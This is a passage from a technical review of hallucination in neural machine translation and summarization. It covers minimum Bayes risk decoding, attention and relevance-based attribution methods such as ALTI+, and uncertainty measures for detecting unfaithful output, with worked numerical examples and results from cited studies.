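| "We found the man" | 0.40 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.35 |
| "Do not pass it" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.40 |

The hallucination is the most frequent output, so choosing the most frequent sample would select it. Minimum Bayes risk decoding chooses "We found him" because it resembles the other correct translations. An empty output would score much lower because it would share no words with the others.

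The example also shows where the method fails. If "Do not pass it" came up a third time, its average would be 0.50 and the average for "We found him" would fall to 0.36. The method protects against hallucinations that are rare or differ from one another, but not when a model produces the same wrong sentence most of the time, as Raunak and colleagues' models did after training on 21 repeated false pairs.

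Searching for the mode is a special case of the same rule. If u is 1 for identical sentences and 0 otherwise, the average for a candidate is the share of samples identical to it, which approaches its probability as the number of samples grows.

### Tests on copies and hallucinations

With 30 samples per sentence, Eikema and Aziz's method averaged a METEOR score of 26.0 on the Nepali and Sinhala test sets, compared with 24.3 for beam search. On German it scored 34.4, below beam search's 37.1. The method also used METEOR as the utility for choosing among samples, so the comparison favours it. Eikema and Aziz did not count hallucinations.

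Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether minimum Bayes risk decoding avoids particular failures. They expected it to avoid outputs that are probable but unlike the other probable outputs. Most of their tests used 100 samples and a utility function based on overlapping character sequences.

When about 10% of the training examples were copies of the source, beam search copied around 50% of sentences, and minimum Bayes risk decoding copied fewer than 10%. When copies made up between 5% and 25% of the training data, the two methods could differ in translation quality by more than 10 BLEU points. Both methods used the same trained model, so these differences must come from the rule for choosing an output. Müller and Sennrich note that the setting is artificial, since engineers can easily remove copies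 from the data.

To test for hallucinations, they used Müller and colleagues' benchmark, again with a system trained on medical text. The new method scored higher than beam search on two of the four unfamiliar domains, and returned fewer hallucinations than either beam search or single samples. Hallucinations were, on average, less similar to the rest of the sample pool than other outputs were, which is how the method is supposed to avoid them.

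The evidence that the method reduces detached hallucinations is much weaker than the evidence that it reduces copying, because Müller and Sennrich counted an output as a hallucination if its character overlap with the reference was below 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1. Almost any two English sentences share many letters and short sequences of letters, so an unrelated but fluent sentence would usually score higher. The cut-off probably catches mainly outputs that are extremely short or otherwise abnormal. The same criterion later flagged only two outputs in Guerreiro and colleagues' collection of 1.3 million.

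Length bias remained, but now depended on the utility. In German-French translation, the references averaged 20.2 tokens. Translations averaged 20.9 tokens with a utility that rewards covering everything in the other sample, and 18.0 with one that penalizes extra material. The method still overused common words, though less than beam search did.

### More samples and better measures

Unlike beam search, minimum Bayes risk decoding seems to benefit from more computation. In *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Eikema and Aziz (2021) increased the number of samples from 30 to 405, and translation quality rose steadily for all their language pairs, both on BLEU and on the score they used as the utility. They therefore found no counterpart to the beam search curse. But comparing 405 candidates with 405 samples takes 164,025 comparisons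 for a single sentence. Comparing a larger set of candidates with only 100 samples gave better results with fewer comparisons.

Later work is less reassuring about the utility. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, translated English into German with five utilities and scored the results on six measures. When the utility was COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings, the COMET score rose by 8.0 points over a baseline without the method, four other measures rose by between 0.5 and 4.9 points, and BLEU fell by 0.5. With a utility based on character overlap, the method once chose "postponieren", a German-looking version of "postpone", over the ordinary verb "verschieben".

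The method therefore does not guard against errors that its utility function fails to penalise. This matters for small hallucinations, such as the addition of North Korea to the translation about a missile program, because a candidate with such an addition may score almost as well as one without it.

Soetedjo and colleagues treat the table of pairwise scores as a noisy signal and keep only its strongest patterns before computing the averages. This improved results on the measures they had not optimized, and it worked better with neural utilities than with those that count overlapping words or characters. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) addresses a different flaw, which is that scores such as BLEU change when the candidate and the sample swap places. Weighting the two directions separately can improve the choice of candidate.

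Better utilities and larger pools can only do so much if the samples themselves are bad. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, derive a limit on how far the chosen output can fall short of the best one, as judged by its average similarity to what human translators would write:

shortfall ≤ 3√(log(1/δ)/n) + (36/n)√(d log d) + 2W

Here n is the number of samples, δ is the chance that the limit fails, and d is the size of the numerical representation from which the utility computes similarity. W measures how far the model's distribution is from that of human translators. The first two terms shrink as n grows, but the third doesn't depend on n. Halving the first term takes four times as many samples.

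The formula's structure is more useful than its numbers. With 256 samples and a representation of 768 numbers, a common size, the second term alone is about 10, although the utility in this analysis can never exceed 1. The proof also assumes a kind of utility that excludes COMET. But the third term matches what the "Do not pass it" example suggests. On unfamiliar text, a model's distribution may be far from that of human translators, and drawing more samples from it will not bring it closer.

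Sampling from several models might reduce hallucinations. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (Daheim, Meister and colleagues, 2025) draws candidates from a set of models whose parameters are all plausible given the training data. A hallucination caused by chance features of one model's training should then resemble few of the samples from the others. Daheim and colleagues report better outputs and fewer hallucinations, both for models trained from scratch and for fine-tuned pretrained models, with larger gains when the models' predictions differed more. However, models trained on the same noisy pairs could still produce the same false translation.

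## Measurements inside the network: attention and reliance on the source

Several of the explanations so far assume that a hallucinating model uses too little of the source. Outputs and probabilities are only indirect evidence of this, so researchers have also looked inside the network, starting with the cross-attention weights. In an ordinary translation, the largest weights move through the source as the decoder generates the output, but during a hallucination they often stay on the same few source tokens.

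Agarwal and colleagues reported signs of hallucination in the attention weights of their recurrent models. In a Transformer, Bérard and colleagues found almost all the attention weight on the end-of-sentence token, a marker the system adds to every source. They averaged the weights over all attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism) in the decoder's last layer, and later work such as *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* does the same.

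Bérard and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fed a mismatched training pair through the network, with the false target as the output. Their third data filter relied on this pattern. For each pair, they computed how spread out the attention weights were and how many French words received little attention over the whole sentence. They chose the cut-offs by hand.

Raunak and colleagues measured this pattern in memorized sentences rather than hallucinations. They calculated the entropy of attention, −Σ a log a, where the a's are the attention weights at one step. The entropy is zero if one token has all the weight and log n if n tokens share it equally. It averaged 1.85 for memorized sentences and 2.70 for random ones. With natural logarithms, these values correspond to an even spread over about 6 and 15 tokens, respectively. The last source token received 0.35 of the attention in memorized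 sentences and 0.25 in random ones.

Raunak and colleagues take this as further evidence that memorization and hallucination are linked. However, the averages cover whole sets of sentences, including ones on which the model did not hallucinate even after perturbation. They also don't appear to be adjusted for sentence length. The entropy for a ten-token sentence cannot exceed 2.3, so if the memorized sentences were shorter, their length could explain part of the difference.

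### Why attention weights are weak evidence

How much a source token adds to a prediction depends on both its attention weight and the length of the vector that the weight multiplies, called the value vector. A token with a large weight contributes almost nothing if its value vector is tiny. Suppose the end-of-sentence token has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.01, while "gefunden" has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 1. Their contributions have lengths of 0.009 and 0.1, so "gefunden" adds about 11 times as much.

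Real models come close to this example. In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) trained a German-English Transformer on European Parliament proceedings and found that the end-of-sentence token had a near-zero value vector in every head. They repeated the training from five random starting points, and in at least one run the final full stop took over this role.

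The decoder adds the result of cross-attention to a vector that represents the output so far. If most of the attention weight is on a token whose vector is close to zero, the output so far dominates the sum. Attention to the end of the source can therefore remove most of the source's influence for one step. This also happens in good translations. After "ladies and", the model can predict "gentlemen" with little information from the German, and most of the attention goes to the final tokens. The fixed attention pattern in hallucinations may mean that the source has little influence for a whole sentence, but high attention to the last token at a given step does not by itself indicate a fault.

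Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that attention helps explain predictions, provided it is not taken to show which source word produced which output word. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, are more sceptical. They argue that if two contradictory sets of attention weights lead to the same word, neither can be the reason for it. In a recurrent German-English model, they altered the weights for one output token at a time by shuffling them, making them all equal, or removing the largest.

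For 68% of function words, such as "the" and "of", and 21% of content words, at least one of these changes left the prediction the same. In one sentence, the model still translated "verfügbar" as "accessible" when "verfügbar" had zero weight and "alle" (everyone) had the most. Attention still mattered, because when all the weights were zero, the model kept none of its original content words and, among function words, only commas.

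Such results occur partly because the encoder mixes information between words. The vector at the position of "alle" also carries information about its neighbours. In the Transformer that Ferrando and colleagues later studied, the source token at the same position accounted for only 41% of the contribution to an encoder output.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

A better measure has to follow a prediction back through the whole network. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) does this for Transformers by adapting layer-wise relevance propagation, a method from image recognition. The method starts with the score of the model's most likely next token and treats it as a total of 1. It divides this total among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among the units that feed into it,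 and continues back to the input tokens, keeping the total at 1 throughout.

For an ordinary layer, let zᵢⱼ be what unit i adds to unit j, that is, the value of i multiplied by the weight of the connection. If j has relevance Rⱼ, then, leaving aside constant terms, i receives

Rⱼ · max(0, zᵢⱼ) / Σₖ max(0, zₖⱼ)

Suppose a unit with relevance 0.6 has three inputs contributing 3, 1 and −2. The rule counts only positive contributions, so the first input receives 0.45, the second 0.15 and the third nothing. Some operations in a Transformer, including the one that makes attention weights add up to one, are not simple sums. For these, Voita and colleagues use a linear approximation and divide the relevance according to its terms.

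At each decoder layer, cross-attention passes part of the relevance to the encoder, and the method traces this part back to the source tokens. The rest goes to the preceding output tokens. The two parts add up to 1, so a source contribution of 0.7 means the preceding output contributed 0.3. For the first token of a translation, the source contribution is always 1 because there is no preceding output.

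The division depends on the choice of rule. Voita and colleagues also tried counting negative contributions, but rejected this because the resulting patterns did not look reasonable. Source contributions are therefore more useful for comparing models or situations under the same rule than as absolute numbers.

They applied the method to English-French Transformers and averaged the results across 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length. The source contribution declined over the course of a sentence, as the decoder had more of its own output to condition on. To imitate hallucination, they gave the model the beginning of an unrelated French sentence and measured the source contribution to its next prediction. This contribution dropped sharply at every position, even when the unrelated text was a single token. The remaining contribution was spread widely over the source tokens.

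Voita and colleagues also tested Wang and Sennrich's claim that exposure bias makes models rely too heavily on their own output. Minimum risk training raised the source contribution, both when the model continued its own translations and when it continued unrelated text. A simpler method, replacing 10% of the preceding target tokens with random ones during training, also raised it in both cases. Replacing source tokens had little effect on the source contribution when the model continued its own translations and lowered it when the model continued unrelated text.

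The experiment with random target tokens adds useful evidence on exposure bias because it keeps the usual loss for each token and changes only the model's input. But random tokens also make the preceding output less reliable, and a model should learn to rely less on any input that is often wrong. Source contribution was also lower after training with corrupted sources, which fits this simpler explanation. Voita and colleagues did not count hallucinations in any of these models.

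In models trained on between 1 million and 30 million sentence pairs, more data generally meant a higher source contribution, concentrated on fewer source tokens at each step. This may help explain why systems trained on little data so often produce fluent text unrelated to the source. During training, the source contribution first fell, then rose, and finally changed little.

### ALTI+

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, developed a different method, ALTI+, which works forward from the inputs. It uses the fact that an attention layer's output is a sum of vectors, one for each token it draws on. The closer one of these vectors is to the sum, the larger its contribution. If y is the sum and t one of the vectors, the contribution of t is proportional to

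max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − t‖)

where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's components. In a cross-attention layer, suppose the vector for the output so far is (3, 1), a source word adds (1, 1), and the end-of-sentence token adds (0, 0). The sum is (4, 2), which has a size of 6. The first vector differs from it by 2 and scores 4, the second differs by 4 and scores 2, and the third differs by 6 and scores 0. The output so far therefore contributes two thirds and the source word one third. The end-of-sentence token contributes nothing, however large its attention weight.

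ALTI+ next divides the two thirds among the individual output tokens, using the same calculation for the layer in which the decoder attends to its own output. To combine layers, it multiplies the contributions along each path through the network and adds the products. If a source token contributes 40% of an encoder vector, which in turn contributes 30% of a decoder vector, the token contributes 12% of the decoder vector along that path.

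Ferrando and colleagues compared the contributions in one decoder layer with human judgements of which words translate each other. The error rate was 38.8%, against 47.7% for raw attention weights. They also found that, in almost every layer, the output so far contributed more when the end-of-sentence token received more attention, which supports the idea of a switch.

To study hallucination, they inserted an unknown-word token into the text the decoder had already written. They then selected translations whose BLEU score was at least 20 before the insertion and at most 3 after it. In these cases the model largely ignored the source. In a multilingual model, they found that the source contributed much less to translations from English into Zulu and Xhosa than to translations from English into French and Spanish. When the model translated from Zulu and Xhosa into English, the source contributed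 about as much as it did for the larger languages. They suggest that a model stops relying on the source more easily when it is generating a language it has seen little of, but they did not check whether the translations into Zulu and Xhosa contained more hallucinations.

ALTI+ leaves out some of the network's operations, including the last step, which turns the decoder's final vector into probabilities. It can therefore estimate what contributed to that vector, but it cannot explain why one word was more probable than another.

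### Hallucinations the model produced itself

Both of these experiments interfered with the text the decoder had already generated. A model continuing an unrelated sentence it was given may behave differently from one that generated such a sentence itself. Xu and colleagues therefore applied relevance propagation, using Voita and colleagues' rule, to the hallucinations they had produced by altering English source sentences. They compared each hallucination with the model's translation of the unaltered sentence.

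The source contribution was slightly higher in the hallucinations, by about 0.1. The end-of-sentence token accounted for 10.8% of the source contribution in hallucinations and 11.2% in the original translations, so there was no sign of special reliance on it. Both results contradict what most earlier researchers expected.

Hallucinations differed in how the contributions were distributed among the source tokens. They drew mainly on a few tokens, especially at the beginning of the sentence, even when the misspellings or capital letters were at random positions. The distribution also hardly changed from one output token to the next. To measure this staticity, Xu and colleagues divided the output into segments of one to three tokens, averaged the source contributions within each, and computed the cosine similarity of neighbouring segments, which is 1 when the proportions are identical.

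The table gives the average difference between hallucinations and original translations, in standard deviations. For the first measure, a negative number means fewer source tokens made a large contribution.

| Measure | Calculated from | Repetitive hallucinations | Other hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source tokens with a large contribution | Attention | −1.03 | +0.51 |
| Share of source tokens with a large contribution | Relevance | −1.05 | −1.13 |
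| Staticity | Attention | +1.92 | −1.10 |
| Staticity | Relevance | +3.16 | +2.16 |

For the more fluent hallucinations, attention weights and relevance propagation gave opposite results on both measures. Fixed attention may therefore be typical mainly of repetitive output. The differences in the first measure are probably somewhat exaggerated, because Xu and colleagues chose the threshold for a "large" contribution that best separated the two groups.

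Staticity also helped identify hallucinations on unaltered text. Xu and colleagues trained a small classifier on staticity and the contributions of the first and last source tokens. Removing staticity greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy, while removing the token contributions made much less difference. The classifier did not use the balance between source and preceding output, so this test did not directly compare that balance with staticity. The evidence against the balance as a predictor comes from the altered sentences, where the balance moved slightly in the wrong direction.

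Their finding that a few tokens dominate seems to conflict with *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution*, which used another attribution method on Romanian-English translations. Source contributions there were more spread out in translations that human judges had rated very poor (average entropy 3.91) than in very good ones (3.51). Voita and colleagues also found a wider spread after unrelated text.

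These results can all be true, because the entropy describes a single step, while Xu and colleagues averaged over the whole translation. Suppose that in a good translation of "Wir haben ihn gefunden", each of the four output tokens draws 85% of its source contribution from a different German word and 5% from each of the others. The entropy at each step is 0.59, but every word contributes 25% over the whole sentence. In a hallucination, the four words might contribute 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% at every step. The entropy is higher, at 1.28, but two words contribute 70% of the total over the whole sentence. The similarity between neighbouring steps is 0.12 in the good translation and 1 in the hallucination.

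The example also suggests how a model can hallucinate even when the source contribution is high. If the source supplies the same mixture of information at every step, it can strongly influence each prediction without indicating which word the decoder should translate next.

### Cause or symptom?

Even where the source contribution falls, the hallucination may be the cause. When Voita et al. and Ferrando et al. changed the preceding output, the source contribution dropped, which shows that wrong output can cause low reliance on the source. Low reliance may then make the decoder continue producing wrong output, as Wang and Sennrich's account of exposure bias suggests. But it cannot explain the first word of a hallucination, because the source contribution at that point is 1 by definition.

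Bérard and colleagues' filter supports the same reading of the attention pattern. They fed mismatched pairs through the network, so the unrelated output was given in advance and the pattern resulted from it. The filter worked because the pattern is a useful sign of a mismatch, and this would be true whether or not fixed attention ever causes a hallucination.

The problem may also start in the encoder. Yan and colleagues examined the parts of the network separately and found that hallucination often accompanies a deficient encoder. If the encoder represents an unfamiliar sentence poorly, the decoder cannot recover the meaning by attending more to that representation, and training may even have taught the decoder to give it little weight. This evidence is also correlational, since an unusual sentence could produce poor representations and separately lead to hallucination in some other way.

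To show that low reliance on the source is a cause of hallucination, an experimenter would have to increase the source's influence in a trained model without changing its training data, the preceding output or the search procedure. Human judges should then find fewer hallucinations, and the drop should be larger than after an equally large change elsewhere in the network. For sentences the model translates well, reducing the source's influence should produce fluent but unrelated text. Moradi and colleagues removed all attention, which is too drastic a change for this test, and they recorded its effect only on single tokens.

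*Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* describes a real intervention, though one that works through further training. It added a penalty to the loss for spreading contributions widely over the source:

loss = ordinary loss + 5 × average entropy of the source contributions

The comparison model received the same further training without the penalty. It correctly translated a statement that Ludmila Gorbul had founded a periodical in July 1996, but added that the periodical appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union. The model trained with the penalty left out the Official Journal.

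The evaluation had no reference translations, so it used Google Translate to translate the English outputs back into Romanian and compared the result with the source. BLEU rose from 10.71 to 24.46 on the sentences with the worst original translations. But it also rose from 35.29 to 44.90 on sentences that the original model had translated well, so much of the gain may have little to do with hallucination. More literal translations would also score higher on this test, since they are easier to translate back into the original wording. The study did not count hallucinations before and after the training. The penalty acts on how widely the source contributions are spread, not on how large they are compared with those of the preceding output, so the experiment does not directly test whether low reliance on the source causes hallucinations.

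## Correlating a model's uncertainty with its hallucinations

Tracing a prediction back to the source takes special methods, and the result depends on the method. Measuring a model's uncertainty is much easier because it requires only the probabilities the model gives the possible next tokens. If models hallucinate mainly when they are uncertain, we could use these probabilities to detect hallucinations while the model is still writing.

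The usual measure is the entropy of the next-token distribution:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Raunak and colleagues applied the same entropy formula to attention weights. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.693, and 32,000 give about 10.4.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Some uncertainty comes from the task itself. The German "gefunden" can mean "found" or "discovered", and more training data would not settle the choice, because both are right. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mostly on English that is used in a language with little text.

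A single predicted distribution cannot show which kind of uncertainty is present, but an ensemble of models trained on the same data from different random starting points can help. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of the individual models' entropies, and the epistemic part is the remainder, which measures how much the models disagree.

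Suppose an ensemble has two members and only two tokens are possible. The first two columns give the probability that each member assigns to the first token.

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same average prediction, 0.5, and the same total uncertainty. But in the first row each member gives a fairly high probability to a different token, while in the second both members split their probability roughly evenly. In the third row both kinds of uncertainty are close to zero, whether or not the token is correct.

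### Captions and tables

*On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (Xiao and Wang, 2021) proposed that uncertainty was a common theme in earlier explanations of hallucination in different tasks. Xiao and Wang tested the idea on image captioning and on writing sentences from tables.

In all four captioning models trained for the study, the share of hallucinated objects, meaning those not in the photograph, rose with the entropy of the prediction. The study also included a manual check of the verbs in 400 captions per model. At an entropy of 0.8 or less, at most 3% of the verbs did not fit the picture, compared with 22% to 44% at an entropy above 4.0. Most verbs were therefore correct even in the highest group. One model had an entropy of 4.80 when it correctly named a motorcycle overgrown with vines, and 5.29 when it mistook candles for a cake.

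Xiao and Wang used ensembles of five models and found that hallucination correlated more strongly with epistemic uncertainty (0.27 to 0.36) than with aleatoric uncertainty (0.13 to 0.30). The epistemic correlation was higher for every type of model, though for one of them the difference was small (0.313 versus 0.299). All these correlations are weak, and even the highest accounts for only about 13% of the variation.

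For the second task, they trained a recurrent model on about 121,000 Wikipedia tables with matching sentences. They then compared the 5% of its generated sentences with the highest average entropy, the middle 5% and the lowest 5%.

| Average entropy | Faithful to the table | Fluent | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.83 to 3.74 | 41.3% | 46.0% | 10.2 |
| 0.83 to 0.89 | 78.9% | 87.3% | 31.5 |
| 0.04 to 0.27 | 99.0% | 100% | 72.8 |

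The differences are large, but fluency fell along with faithfulness. High entropy therefore indicated bad sentences in general, many of them too garbled to count as hallucinations.

### Penalizing uncertainty in the search

Xiao and Wang then changed beam search so that it avoids uncertain predictions. Each candidate y for a source x gets the score

log P(y | x) − λ · u(y | x)

where u is the candidate's uncertainty, added up over its tokens, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose one candidate has a log-probability of −4.0 and an uncertainty of 0.10, and another has −4.6 and 0.04. Ordinary beam search prefers the first. With λ = 20, the scores become −6.0 and −5.4, and the second wins.

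The penalty reduced hallucination in captions, but the captions also mentioned fewer objects. These are the results for one of the four models:

| Penalty | Objects mentioned | Hallucinated objects | Generic captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,328 | 5.5% | 0% |
| Epistemic, λ = 20 | 7,078 | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| Epistemic, λ = 80 | 6,493 | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| Aleatoric, λ = 1 | 6,800 | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| Aleatoric, λ = 4 | 4,349 | 4.1% | 28.4% |

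By these figures, the largest epistemic penalty removed about 170 hallucinated objects and 670 correct ones, or four correct objects for each hallucinated one. Random deletion would have removed about 17 correct objects for each hallucinated one. The largest aleatoric penalty removed about 12, only slightly better than random deletion, and made more than a quarter of the captions generic, such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for".

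On the table data, a small epistemic penalty raised the share of faithful sentences from 79% to 84%, but with 100 sentences rated per setting, this could be chance. Doubling the penalty lowered the share to 80%. BLEU fell from 40.1 without the penalty to 33.6 with the small penalty and 27.4 with the doubled one. The share of fluent sentences fell from 92% to 83% and then 73%.

One table recorded Janet Gaynor's Academy Award for the film *7th Heaven*. Ordinary beam search produced a sentence in which she won it "for his performance in janet gaynor". With the uncertainty penalty, the sentence ended after the award, which removed the error but still left out the film. The penalty could also remove correct facts, such as the mention of the 2008 Olympics in a sentence about an athlete's score. Xiao and Wang acknowledge that limiting a sentence's total uncertainty can make it shorter and worse.

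### Rewarding dependence on the source

Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) take another approach in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. They let the model continue when it is uncertain, but change how the search ranks the next tokens. They suspect that an uncertain summarizer falls back on text that was frequent in training, much as Macduff Hughes had said of Google Translate's prophecies.

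They first looked for a link between uncertainty and unsupported content. They took 500 XSum reference summaries in which annotators had marked everything the article does not support, and ran them through two summarizers, a Transformer trained only on XSum and a version of the pretrained model BART. In one model, entropy averaged 3.11 at the first token of an unsupported passage and 2.39 at supported tokens. In the other, it averaged 4.20 and 3.81. The paper's text and appendix differ on which figures belong to which model, but in both models average entropy was higher at the first unsupported token.

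For the rest of an unsupported passage, the averages were 2.45 and 3.74, about the same as for supported tokens. A detector based on entropy would therefore have to flag the passage at its first token. This is consistent with stock phrases and copies of the source, where only the opening is improbable.

However, journalists wrote these summaries, so the test shows where a person added a fact, not where a model invented one. The comparison may also partly reflect grammar. Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020) found in *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty* that a summarizer's entropy tends to rise at the start of a new phrase, because many continuations are possible. An unsupported passage often starts with a new phrase, whereas the supported tokens include all the words in the middle of supported phrases. Comparing the first tokens of supported and unsupported phrases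 would be fairer.

The new score applies only when the entropy reaches a threshold:

score(y) = log P(y | earlier tokens, x) − λ · log P(y | earlier tokens)

The second probability comes from a separate language model that does not take the article as input. With λ = 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the source, which measures how much more probable the source makes the token. Below the threshold, the search uses the first term alone.

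Suppose the article is about a trial in Cardiff and the summarizer has to name a city. It gives "London" a probability of 0.20 and "Cardiff" 0.15, while the language model gives them 0.10 and 0.001. The summarizer's probabilities alone would favor "London". With λ = 0.131, the value chosen for the Transformer trained only on XSum, "London" scores −1.31 and "Cardiff" −0.99, so "Cardiff" is chosen.

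For that Transformer, the method lowered the score of first unsupported tokens by 0.55 on average and the score of supported tokens by 0.35. For BART, the reductions were 0.13 and 0.07. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because van der Poel and colleagues had chosen λ and the threshold partly to make first unsupported tokens improbable in the same 500 summaries.

The summaries written with the new score show little sign of improvement. ROUGE hardly changed, and two automatic measures of factuality moved in opposite directions. For the Transformer, one rose from 0.155 to 0.167 and the other fell from 0.221 to 0.193. Van der Poel and colleagues trust the first more because its detector was trained on XSum, but no human judges evaluated the summaries. In one of their examples, a drunk driver had killed a police support officer. The Transformer's original summary mentioned the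 death of a man, but its summary with the new score stated that the crash "killed a couple".

The method gives the source more influence over the output without retraining the summarizer, so testing it with human judges could help show whether low reliance on the source causes hallucinations. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024) refined the comparison by comparing each token's probability with its probability within the article's domain, because they suspect that an article's topic triggers phrases typical of it. They report more faithful summaries on XSum, again the only dataset they evaluated.

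### Dropout as a cheap ensemble

Training several models takes a lot of compute, but dropout can serve as a substitute. If engineers leave dropout on while the system translates, each run uses a slightly different network, and the runs together act as an ensemble.

In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (2020), Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues used a model's uncertainty to predict how good a translation is without a reference translation. One of their measures is the translation's log-probability per token, averaged over 30 runs with dropout. Another compares the translations from different runs. An Estonian sentence about fishing for Nile perch in Lake Tanganyika came out as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri." With dropout, one run gave "The puzzle is being caught in the chicken's gavel and the coffin." For a sentence that the system translated well,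 the runs differed only in details such as "gap" instead of "split".

Professional translators rated 1,000 test translations of Wikipedia sentences for each of six language pairs. The table shows how four estimates correlate with their ratings. The last estimate comes from a neural network trained on 7,000 rated translations from the same language pair.

| Language pair | Ordinary log-probability | Log-probability with dropout | Similarity of dropout translations | Trained estimator |
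|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala-English | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Nepali-English | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Estonian-English | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Romanian-English | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| English-German | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| English-Chinese | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Dropout improved on the ordinary log-probability for every language pair, and often matched the trained estimator. The English-German correlations are low mainly because nearly all the translations were good, which left little variation to predict. Hallucinations are rare in such a system, so a correlation over all its translations is weak evidence of how well an estimate would find them.

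Averaging log-probability over a sentence can also hide improbable words. Two Estonian-English translations had almost the same ordinary log-probability per token, −0.50 and −0.48, but human ratings of 62 and 1 out of 100. In the translation rated 1, very probable function words offset improbable content words.

Dropout helps most when the text is unfamiliar. For the Estonian system, the average log-probability without dropout barely differed between familiar text (−0.440) and sentences far from the training data (−0.445). With dropout, it fell from −0.592 to −0.685. Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020), in *Wat zei je?*, tested a more extreme case by giving Dutch sentences to a German-English system. The disagreement between dropout translations clearly separated the Dutch sentences from German ones, but the beam search score did not. On familiar text, with 4.6 million training pairs, dropout had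 no advantage over that score.

The more useful kind of uncertainty depends on the type of failure. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, trained ten English-German Transformers and ranked translations by total uncertainty and by disagreement. Total uncertainty was much better at finding translations with low BLEU scores. It scored 45.8, compared with 28.9 for the best measure of disagreement, on a scale where 0 is an uninformative ranking and 100 is a perfect one.

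The result reversed when Malinin and Gales gave the system French sentences, many of which the ensemble copied into its output with high confidence. Total uncertainty was higher for a French sentence than for an English one at most 27% of the time, while the best measures of disagreement were higher for the French sentence about 80% of the time. This partly supports Xiao and Wang's preference for epistemic uncertainty, but low BLEU scores and foreign input are not the same as hallucination.

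Researchers still use these uncertainty measures. *Beyond Glass-Box Features* (2021) added measures based on dropout to trained quality estimators. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) describes token probability and entropy as the best unsupervised measures on its dataset of translation errors.

### Harmless uncertainty and confident errors

Models are often uncertain even when they aren't hallucinating. Xu, Desai and Durrett compared word pairs that a summarizer took from the article with pairs that were new. On news from CNN and the Daily Mail, the median entropy was 0.95 for existing pairs and 2.27 for new ones. On XSum, the medians were 1.20 and 1.75, respectively. A new pair may be an invention or a good paraphrase, so a penalty on entropy discourages both and encourages copying.

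Translation models spread their probability over many wordings. *Are Generative Models Underconfident?* (2025) argues that a low probability may therefore mean only that several continuations are correct, and proposes raising the confidence score when a few tokens dominate the distribution.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) isolates this effect in language models that answer questions by comparing questions that have one correct answer with versions that have several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." Average token entropy was worse at ranking wrong answers above right ones when several answers were acceptable. Its score fell from 0.593 to 0.405, where 0 is a random ranking and 1 a perfect one. All 16 uncertainty measures in the study did worse on these questions, including semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning.

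Splitting the uncertainty with an ensemble solves only part of the problem. If the two tokens in the earlier example are "found" and "discovered", members that give "found" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 disagree strongly, but only about wording. The calculation would still class 0.368 nats of the entropy as epistemic.

Confident errors are harder to detect. A model can learn false translations word for word from repeated pairs, as Raunak and colleagues' model did. Other models trained on the same pairs would probably make the same errors, as in the last row of that example, so neither entropy nor disagreement would reveal them. In ordinary translation, Guerreiro and colleagues found that translations generated with dropout varied for most hallucinations. When they searched these translations for a better version, fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair, which is consistent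 with signs that they contain memorized text.

Language models also make confident errors, sometimes even when they have the relevant knowledge. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports high-certainty hallucinations on questions that the models could answer correctly, and *HACK* (2025) distinguishes these from confident errors caused by wrong or incomplete knowledge.

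## Human annotation of ordinary translations, and tests of detectors

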